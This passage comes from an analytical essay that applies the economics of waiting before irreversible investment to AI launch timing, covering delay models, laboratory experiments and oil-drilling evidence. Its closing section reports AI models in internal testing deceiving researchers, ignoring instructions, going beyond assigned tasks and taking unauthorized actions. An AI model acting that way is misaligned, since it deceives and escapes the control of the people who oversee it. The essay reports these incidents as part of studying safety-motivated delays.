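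Gan's other results show how much depends on that assumption. A year's pause near the start, with the freed computing power going to safety, reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 20 per cent. If safety research achieved nothing, the same pause would reduce it by only 5 percentage points. That smaller reduction would occur because the lab would have more computing power after the pause and would pass through the dangerous later stages more quickly. Safety progress accounts for the other 50 points of the original reduction.

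None of the benefit comes from new information, because Gan's regulator does not know *a* when she commits to a rule and never learns it. Her rule must work in the worst case she cannot exclude, whereas Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit changes with the evidence.

Keeping to a fixed ceiling can make catastrophe more likely. Gan simulates a lab that stays under the ceiling by slowing down and moving the freed computing power into safety research. If that research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, the delay grows to 52 months. With the risk at full speed held at 75 per cent, the ceiling raises the chance of catastrophe to 95 per cent, because the lab spends much longer running dangerous models. News that safety is hard can be a reason to stop waiting, but a fixed ceiling makes the lab wait longer.

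By contrast, evidence that arrives before the regulator commits herself is useful when it is reassuring, because she has planned for the worst case and only evidence against that case lets her relax the plan. If she can rule out any productivity below the fitted value, rather than just below 0.69, she can keep both promises with a policy that sacrifices less service value, only 4.1 per cent over five years.

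### Which inputs drive the answers

The two papers differ less than they appear to. Bostrom calls a 10 per cent yearly fall in risk "moderate", whereas Gan's fitted figure of 8.3 per cent a month amounts to 64 per cent a year. If a launch risk of 75 per cent fell at Gan's rate, Bostrom's basic rule would give a delay of 3.4 years, even though it counts only people now alive. Gan's deadline allows only one year. If risk fell by only 1 per cent a year, Bostrom's rule would give a delay of about eight years for a launch risk of 75 per cent and no delay for a risk of 50 per cent.

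Lowering the full-speed risk in Gan's model from 75 per cent to 25, 10 or 5 per cent leaves the required productivities at 0.57 and 0.69, because Gan tightens the ceiling in proportion. Gan cites estimates this low, including 25 per cent from the forecasting group Samotsvety and medians of 5 to 10 per cent in surveys of AI researchers. The required productivity depends far more on whether knowledge lasts. If half of it became useless as AI advanced, the policy of learning first would need a productivity of 1.07, more than the fitted value.

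Nobody has measured the rate of safety progress, but people might learn it while they wait. Bostrom's model can be used to estimate roughly the value of learning it. Suppose launching today carries a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that this risk will fall by either 1 or 50 per cent a year, with equal odds. Launching today gives people another 700 years of life on average. If they never learn which rate is correct, the best time to launch is after about 3.5 years, which raises the average to 948. If they learn the rate after one year, it is best to launch immediately if progress is slow and wait another 2.9 years if it is fast, which raises the average to 961.

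Waiting gains 261 years, of which 248 come from safety progress and 13 from learning. The bad news that progress is slow leads to an earlier launch.

Neither model can show whether anyone would carry out the best plan. Gan assumes that the lab obeys, that outsiders can measure the hazard and that a rival only sets a fixed limit on delay. Bostrom treats the launch date as a free choice, but warns that real attempts to delay could push development into secret programmes or less careful countries. In that case the risk might rise during the wait, and a government deciding whether to order a delay would learn little from the best delay for an obedient lab.

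## Laboratory tests of the principle

Bostrom and Gan calculate when people should launch, but people may choose a different time. Economists have studied how people choose between committing now and waiting for news, mostly by paying students to make small investments. In *Investment under Uncertainty*, John List and Michael Haigh tested the bad news principle directly on 75 undergraduates and 55 traders from the Chicago Board of Trade, a futures and options exchange.

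### A contract that pays 12 or 1

One of their contracts costs 10 units and pays 3 immediately. The experimenter then spins a bingo cage, which is equally likely to release a dark ball or a light one. The contract pays another 12 units if the ball is dark and 1 if it is light. Anyone who has not bought the contract before the draw can still buy it afterwards for 10, but without the immediate 3.

Buying at once is worth 3 + 6.5 − 10 = −0.5 on average. Someone who waits buys only after a dark ball and earns 2 half the time, so waiting is worth 1. She should not buy at once under either the net present value rule or the options model, which includes the value of waiting.

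If the high payoff is 16 instead of 12, buying at once is worth 1.5 and waiting is worth 3. Under the net present value rule she should now buy at once, but under the options model she should still wait. The same is true if the high payoff is 20, when buying at once is worth 3.5 and waiting is worth 5. As in Bernanke's proof, the high payoff cancels out of the difference between the two values, so waiting is always worth 1.5 more.

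A buyer who waits gives up 3 and gains half the difference between 10 and the low payoff, so she should wait if the low payoff is below 4 and buy at once if it is above 4. List and Haigh combined three high payoffs with three low ones. Students made 279 decisions and traders made 252.

| High payoff | Low payoff | Value of buying at once | Value of waiting | Students who bought at once | Traders who bought at once |
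|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 8% | 39% |
| 12 | 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 67% | 78% |
| 12 | 7 | 2.5 | 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 16 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 21% | 42% |
| 16 | 5 | 3.5 | 3 | 52% | 72% |
| 16 | 7 | 4.5 | 3 | 91% | 78% |
| 20 | 1 | 3.5 | 5 | 19% | 31% |
| 20 | 5 | 5.5 | 5 | 69% | 63% |
| 20 | 7 | 6.5 | 5 | 89% | 63% |

In the two contracts where the rules give different answers, 21 and 19 per cent of students bought at once, so about four in five followed the options model. The traders followed it less closely, with 42 and 31 per cent buying at once. Some traders seem to have bought at once every time. In the first contract, where buying at once is wrong under both rules, 39 per cent still did so, but the figure falls to 8 per cent when List and Haigh leave out those who always bought at once.

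Raising the low payoff from 1 to 5 significantly increased immediate buying by students at every level of the high payoff. For traders, the increase was significant when the high payoff was 12 or 16, but not when it was 20, a case that only 16 traders faced. Changing the high payoff had no significant effect in any comparison for either group.

With so few people facing each contract, these comparisons could easily miss a moderate effect. They also treat every decision as independent, although each person made several. To correct for this, List and Haigh ran a regression on all the decisions, allowing for differences between individuals. For students, each extra unit of low payoff roughly doubled the odds of buying at once. Each extra unit of high payoff raised them by about a quarter, but this effect was just short of significance at the 5 per cent level. For traders, each extra unit of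 low payoff raised the odds by about 60 per cent, and the high payoff had no detectable effect.

A simple present-value calculation gives the two payoffs equal weight, so people who relied on it should have responded about equally to both. Neither the students nor the traders did. Only the traders ignored the high payoff, as the principle predicts, even though the students chose correctly more often when the rules gave different answers.

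### Loss aversion as a rival explanation

Loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losses more than one likes gains of the same size, could produce much the same results even if people ignored the value of waiting. Someone who buys at once loses 6 after a light ball if the low payoff is 1, loses 2 if it is 5, and breaks even if it is 7. After a dark ball she gains 5, 9 or 13, depending on the high payoff.

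Suppose she feels losses 2.3 times as strongly as gains and never thinks about waiting. A loss of 6 then feels like 13.8, which outweighs even a gain of 13, so she refuses every contract with a low payoff of 1. A loss of 2 feels like 4.6, which is less than the smallest gain, so she buys all the others. Her choices match the options model on all nine contracts.

List and Haigh recruited traders partly to test whether loss aversion alone explained the students' choices. Several earlier studies had found that experienced market participants show little or no loss aversion, so if it did, the low payoff should have had little influence on traders. The low payoff clearly influenced traders, though somewhat less than it influenced students. Less experienced traders also responded to it more than experienced ones did. List and Haigh favor the explanation that traders follow the options model and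 students combine it with some loss aversion.

This explanation depends on traders being less loss-averse. In *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, Haigh and List tested traders from the same exchange for myopic loss aversion, which combines loss aversion with a habit of judging results over short periods. They expected traders to show less of it than students, but traders showed more. List and Haigh argue that because this tendency has two parts, the finding does not show which group is more loss-averse.

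### When every outcome is a loss

List and Haigh also responded with a separate experiment in which 75 students made nine choices each, or 675 in total. Each student received $25 and a contract that would certainly lose $10. The student could trade it for a risky contract before a coin flip, or wait for the result and then decide. Trading after the flip cost an extra $3.

In one case, the risky contract lost either $16 or $1. Trading at once would lose $8.50 on average. A student who waited would keep her original contract after the bad result and lose $10, or trade after the good one and lose $4. Her average loss would be $7, so she should wait.

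If every outcome is a loss, feeling losses 2.3 times as strongly makes every outcome 2.3 times as bad, so the better choice stays the same. Loss aversion therefore can no longer lead to the same predictions as the options model in the way it could before.

Trading at once was the better choice only in the three cases where the worst possible loss was $12, and 76 to 87 per cent of students traded at once in those cases. When the worst loss was $16 or $20, only 4 to 19 per cent did. Varying the smaller loss among $1, $5 and $7 changed the share who did so by at most 12 percentage points. Of the 75 students, 42 chose the option with the better average in all nine cases.

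The result depends on students treating the $25 as already theirs and counting every payment as a loss from it. List and Haigh acknowledge that nobody knows whether the students did. A student might instead have taken the certain loss of $10 as her starting point. Trading for the contract that lost $16 or $1 would then feel like losing $6 or gaining $9. Those are the same outcomes as buying the earlier contract that paid 16 or 1, so loss aversion could again explain her choice.

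### Learning to wait

Other experiments tested whether people wait long enough, rather than whether they ignore good news. In *Learning to wait*, Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009) showed participants an investment whose value moved up and down on a screen. Participants could pay a fixed cost at any moment to receive the current value, but the opportunity might vanish before they did. The best rule was to invest when the value first reached a certain multiple of the cost.

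The experiment had four treatments, which differed in how much subjects could gain by waiting. In the most demanding one, the value rose or fell by 3 per cent five times a second, and subjects should have waited until it was about 1.8 times the cost. Opportunities lasted about a minute on average.

In the working-paper version, *A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, 69 people played 80 rounds each. In the treatment where waiting was worth little, they invested at close to the best value on average. In the other three treatments they invested too early, but approached the best value by the last 20 rounds. They reliably adjusted after losing by investing early. Their reactions to opportunities that vanished while they waited varied more from person to person, but were stronger on average. In simulations, this way of learning eventually led to nearly optimal choices.

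This experiment does not test the bad news principle itself, because its investors receive a single payment and miss any later rise in value. They therefore have reason to regret good news that arrives after they commit, whereas Bernanke's investor would still benefit from such news.

In *Real Options* (Yavas and Sirmans, 2005), most subjects invested too early when they had no competition for the investment. But when they had to bid against others for the right to invest, their bids generally reflected the value of being able to wait, and they bid more when future cash flows were more uncertain.

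People can also wait too long. In *Learning to hesitate*, Descamps, Massoni and Page (2019) asked 162 students to guess which of two urns a computer had chosen. One urn held six white balls and four black, and the other held four white and six black. A correct guess earned $20. Before guessing, students could pay to see balls drawn from the chosen urn, with each ball put back before the next draw. The table shows the average number of balls they saw.

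| Price per ball | Best number on average | Number students saw |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 19.1 | 9.4 |
| $0.50 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| $1.00 | 1 | 4.2 |

Students did not wait long enough when information was cheap and waited too long when it was expensive, losing 10 to 25 per cent of what they could have earned. Over 80 rounds, they improved in the two treatments with expensive information but not in the one with cheap information. It made no significant difference whether the instructions described the $20 as a prize to win or as money they might lose.

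In the published version, Descamps and colleagues (2021) show that random errors in comparing the two choices can explain this pattern. Someone who should see 19 balls has many chances to stop too soon by mistake, while someone who should see only one will mostly make the mistake of continuing.

Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for Claude Henry's prediction that people who expect to learn more before their next choice will make a less irreversible choice today.

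### Rivals and unknown odds

*Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008) found that competition greatly reduced waiting. The 72 students faced the same kind of moving investment, and their costs varied between 50 and 80. In some rounds each student had an opportunity to herself, and in others three students competed and only the first to invest earned anything.

Students on their own typically invested when the value reached 80 or 87, depending on how much they stood to gain by waiting. Students with two rivals invested at about 66 in both cases. As the theory predicts, changes that should make a lone investor wait longer clearly affected lone investors but had no detectable effect on competitors. The experiment captures only part of the race that Tan describes, because the students risked losing an opportunity to a rival but no investment could harm everyone.

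In most of these experiments, people were told the odds, which nobody can do for a launch. *Willingness to Wait Under Risk and Ambiguity* (Della Seta, Gryglewicz and Kort, 2013) compared known and unknown odds. Students could pay 10 euros for a project whose value started at 9.80 euros and grew by about 3 per cent a second. Each second, the project had either a 5 or a 10 per cent chance of vanishing, and the students did not know which.

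One group knew that the two rates were equally likely and invested at about 13.6 euros on average. Another group, which did not know how likely each rate was, waited until about 15.1 euros. Della Seta and colleagues had predicted that people who dislike unknown odds would instead invest sooner, because in this experiment investing brought a certain payment and only waiting was risky.

A third group knew the odds but faced rates of 4 or 11 per cent. They waited until about 15.5 euros, as the theory predicts. When the rates are further apart, each second the project survives is stronger evidence that it is the longer-lasting kind, so there is more to learn by waiting.

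A launch differs from this project because the odds of its own outcome are unknown. In the theory that Della Seta and colleagues discuss, people who dislike unknown odds should then wait longer, but their experiment does not test that case.

### Small stakes and many rounds

The stakes in the main test were tiny. At the exchange rates that List and Haigh give, a unit was worth 1 cent to a student and 4 cents to a trader. In the contract that paid 16 or 1, buying at once instead of waiting cost a student 1.5 cents on average and a trader 6 cents. The traders earned $47 on average, far more than a few contracts could pay at that rate, so either most of the money came from elsewhere or the rate is wrong. The worst result from any contract was a loss of 6 units, after which the participant went on to the next one.

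Repeated play also makes these experiments a poor guide to how a society would handle a launch. Subjects in the experiment by Oprea and colleagues learned to wait by investing too early and trying again, but a society that launches too early may not get another try. The subjects' first rounds are therefore the closer comparison, and in three of the four treatments subjects began by investing too early.

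None of these experiments could show whether the bad news principle applies to a transition. List and Haigh built Bernanke's assumptions into their contracts. Nobody else could buy a contract first, the draw took place whether or not anyone had bought, and waiting never changed the later payoffs. The advantage of waiting in the contract that paid 16 or 1 therefore followed arithmetically from its terms, and the experiment tested only whether people would act on it.

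## What firms and AI developers have done

List and Haigh's students and traders risked a few cents on each contract. An oil company spends several hundred thousand dollars to drill a well in Texas, and it can't get that money back if the price of oil falls. It could instead leave the oil in the ground and drill later. In *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, Kellogg (2014) tested whether such companies wait as long as is optimal under the options model.

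### Oil wells in Texas

The setting meets most of Bernanke's assumptions. Drilling a well cannot be undone, and news about the oil price arrives whether or not a particular company drills. Kellogg also limited his study to fields with a single operator, so no rival could pump out the oil while the company waited, and the company could not learn about the reservoir from a neighbour's well.

The sample contained 1,150 wells and covered 1993 to 2003. A typical well cost about $387,000 to drill. Oil prices were fairly stable until 1997 and then swung widely, so the companies faced much more uncertainty in the later years.

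Kellogg needed to know how much people expected the oil price to move, which may differ from how much it had recently moved. He inferred this from the prices of oil options, which are higher when traders expect the oil price to move more.

Kellogg wanted the expected price volatility for oil to be delivered in 18 months, but options with that term traded on only about 18 days a year. According to the article's online appendix, he estimated one-month volatility by extrapolating from options with two to six months left, then converted it to 18 months using the usual relationship between short-term and long-term price movements. As a check, he compared expected one-month volatility, which averaged 30.83 per cent, with actual volatility, which averaged 31.07 per cent.

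In Kellogg's model, a company looks at each site every month and compares the profit from drilling now with the value of waiting. It should drill only if the site is expected to yield enough oil per dollar of drilling cost. The required amount depends on the oil price, its expected volatility and the cost of renting a rig. He estimated how strongly companies respond to volatility, on a scale where 0 means they ignore it and 1 means they respond as the model prescribes.

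He found that, at any given oil price, companies drilled fewer wells when traders expected larger price movements. Some of his estimates were close to 1, and he concluded that the size of the response was consistent with the theory. He also found that a company would lose a significant amount by ignoring volatility, and that expectations taken from option prices explained drilling better than past price movements did.

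The match is less precise than it sounds. When Kellogg allowed for errors in his estimates of how companies expected prices to change, the standard errors of the estimates near 1 roughly tripled. All 1,150 wells also faced the same oil price and volatility, so they provide far fewer than 1,150 independent tests. But Dossani and Elder (2024), in *Uncertainty and investment*, also found that uncertainty about oil prices significantly reduced drilling, using weekly counts of American oil rigs since 2012, when shale drilling was widespread.

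### Why good news matters to an oil company

In a research summary, *How Oil-Price Shocks Affect Producers and Consumers* (2014), Kellogg attributes the value of waiting to the good news that might arrive. A large rise in the oil price makes an undrilled site much more valuable, while a fall can't reduce its value below zero. Bernanke would reply that a company that has already drilled also benefits from the rise.

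This reply is only partly right for oil wells. Kellogg, Soren Anderson and Stephen Salant found that output from existing Texas wells hardly responds to price and declines steadily as the pressure underground falls. A company that drilled early has therefore already sold some of its oil when the price rises.

Suppose a well costs 80 to drill and yields 50 barrels in its first year and 50 afterwards. Oil sells for 1 today, and next year the price will move permanently to 1.5 or 0.5, with even odds. At an interest rate of zero, drilling now is worth 20 and waiting is worth 35. If the high price is 2 instead of 1.5, drilling now is worth 32.5 and waiting is worth 60. The higher possible price raises the advantage of waiting from 15 to 27.5. This is because a company that waits can sell all 100 barrels at the high price, while one that drills now can sell only 50 at that price.

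The good payoff therefore does not cancel out as it does in Bernanke's proof. Kellogg's study is good evidence that companies value waiting before an irreversible investment, but it can't show that only bad news makes them wait. Expected volatility also combines possible rises and falls into one number, so it can't separate their effects.

### Upside and downside uncertainty

Segal, Shaliastovich and Yaron (2015), in *Good and Bad Uncertainty*, tried to separate the two kinds of uncertainty for the whole American economy between 1930 and 2012. Their example of good uncertainty is the arrival of the web in the 1990s, when many people expected new opportunities but did not know how large they would be. Their example of bad uncertainty is the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, when people knew the economy was getting worse but not by how much.

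Segal and colleagues started with the monthly growth of industrial production. They squared the difference between each month's growth and the average, then added up the squares for each year, with months above the average counting towards a good measure and months below it towards a bad one. If growth was 2 points above average in one month and 1 point below in two others, these months add 4 to the good measure and 2 to the bad one. Firms act on what they expect, so Segal and colleagues then used these totals, together with share prices, interest rates and other data, to predict both measures over the next three years. They treated the predictions as good and bad uncertainty.

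A one-standard-deviation rise in bad uncertainty reduced capital investment by about 3 per cent at its worst point, and investment in research and development by 1.1 per cent. For comparison, the yearly growth of capital investment has a standard deviation of almost 15 per cent. A one-standard-deviation rise in good uncertainty significantly increased both kinds of investment for about five years. Private output growth rose by about 2.5 per cent a year after a rise in good uncertainty and fell by about 1.3 per cent after a rise in bad uncertainty.

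When Segal and colleagues combined the two kinds of uncertainty, the effects largely offset each other. A rise in total uncertainty reduced output growth by only about 0.25 per cent. Measuring only total uncertainty can therefore hide most of the effect of each kind.

Good uncertainty had a positive effect on investment, whereas it should have had none if the bad news principle were the only influence. Good and bad uncertainty tend to rise together, with a 40 per cent correlation between their yearly values, which makes it hard to estimate either effect precisely. But their joint effect on investment was significant at the 1 per cent level over every period from one to five years. Segal and colleagues also applied their method to simulated data in which neither kind of uncertainty affected growth. At short horizons, the estimated effects on consumption and dividends generally had the opposite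 signs to those in the real data, so the method itself is unlikely to have produced the pattern.

Forni, Gambetti and Sala (2025) found a similar result with a different method. In *Downside and Upside Uncertainty Shocks*, they estimated the range of likely future GDP growth and examined what happens when one end moves further out. Economic activity falls when the bad end moves out and rises slightly when the good end does. They argue that earlier studies found uncertainty harmful because the usual measures mostly reflect the bad end.

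In the first study, good uncertainty has a larger effect on output than bad uncertainty does, but in the second its effect is small. There is also firm-level evidence that firms respond only to uncertainty about bad outcomes, as the principle predicts.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Even a clear finding that only downside uncertainty reduces investment would not confirm the bad news principle. In a 2024 preprint of their article, Forni and colleagues point out that downside uncertainty discourages investment in two ways. Firms may wait for news, as in Bernanke's theory, and lenders may charge more because the firms' projects have become riskier. Only the higher borrowing costs would affect a firm that has to invest now or never.

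An upside effect does not refute the principle either. Suppose a project costs 100 and pays 20 at once, then either 110 or 40 a year later, with even odds. Investing now is worth −5, and waiting to learn the second payoff is worth 5. If the good payoff rises to 150, investing now is worth 15 and waiting is worth 25. A firm that can wait should do so in both cases, as Bernanke proved, but a firm that must decide today should reject the first project and accept the second. If the economy contains both kinds of firm, a higher good payoff raises total investment even though it does not change the decisions of the firms to which the principle applies.

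Forni and colleagues explain the upside effect by "growth options", where firms invest for a chance of very high profits. They cite the dot-com bubble as an example. A firm may have to build a website now to be able to expand later. Waiting then has a further drawback that depends on how good the news might be, as it does with technologies that people can learn about only by using them. Long construction times can also make good news matter, if a firm can start early and abandon the project.

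Cause and effect are hard to separate too. The web may have raised investment because it was useful, while also making people less sure how fast the economy would grow. Segal and colleagues' model assumes a direct link from uncertainty to growth rather than deriving it from firms' decisions. None of these measures shows how much a firm would learn by waiting a year, since an economy can be very uncertain for years without producing much useful news.

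To isolate the principle, a researcher would need to take similar firms that could all wait and change only the good news that one group might receive. List and Haigh could do this in a laboratory, but national data do not provide such a comparison.

### A failed test and a postponed start

Two decisions by AI companies in 2026 illustrate the difference between waiting because of bad news and waiting in order to make progress on safety. These decisions do not test the theory, since nobody outside the companies knows what risks they estimated or what they would have done with different information.

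In September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). People had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help, but in internal testing it did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

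This is close to Bernanke's case. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October. If the model had passed the tests, OpenAI would presumably have kept to that plan whether the results were good or excellent, so only a bad result could change the decision. OpenAI did not have to postpone the release to get this news, because it ran the tests beforehand.

OpenAI also had a good fallback, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and could go on selling it. If Astra was worth 90 per cent as much to the company as a successful new model, OpenAI should have held the new one back at any risk of ruinous failure above 10 per cent. A company with nothing else to sell might have accepted a much higher risk.

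OpenAI could reverse its decision at any time by improving the model and releasing it later. A release would also have been partly reversible, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, though it cannot undo harm the model has already caused. The decision was therefore much less final than the launch of a superintelligent system might be.

A model can cause harm while its developers are still testing it, so holding back a release does not remove every danger. Anthropic's pauses in testing and training, like OpenAI's decision, followed bad news. The company disclosed three incidents in July 2026 and then paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also briefly paused its own tests of such models and some training.

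Anthropic gave a different reason for a longer delay in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei said the delay was mainly to give the company time to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it.

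Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice, because developers' actions can change the probability of disaster. Bernanke's investor, by contrast, can only learn the odds. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Such progress depends on what Anthropic does during the delay. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley pointed out that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

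Whether six weeks is long enough to make much difference depends on how fast safety work progresses. Six weeks of work would reduce the risk by about 11 per cent of its initial level at the rate Gan assumes, but by only about 1 per cent at the rate Bostrom calls moderate.

Anthropic could end the delay at any time but could not recover the lost time. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Starting pretraining is also largely reversible, since the company can stop partway or delete the finished model and lose only what it has spent. The main exception is theft, because Anthropic could not get stolen weights back. This is a reason to improve security before the model exists rather than waiting until its release.

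The AI Futures Project thought Amodei's essay was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an international agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei opposes a general pause and believes developers can build AI safely, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Both want to use time to reduce the risk but disagree about how much time that requires, and testing whether today's model is dangerous would not settle that disagreement.
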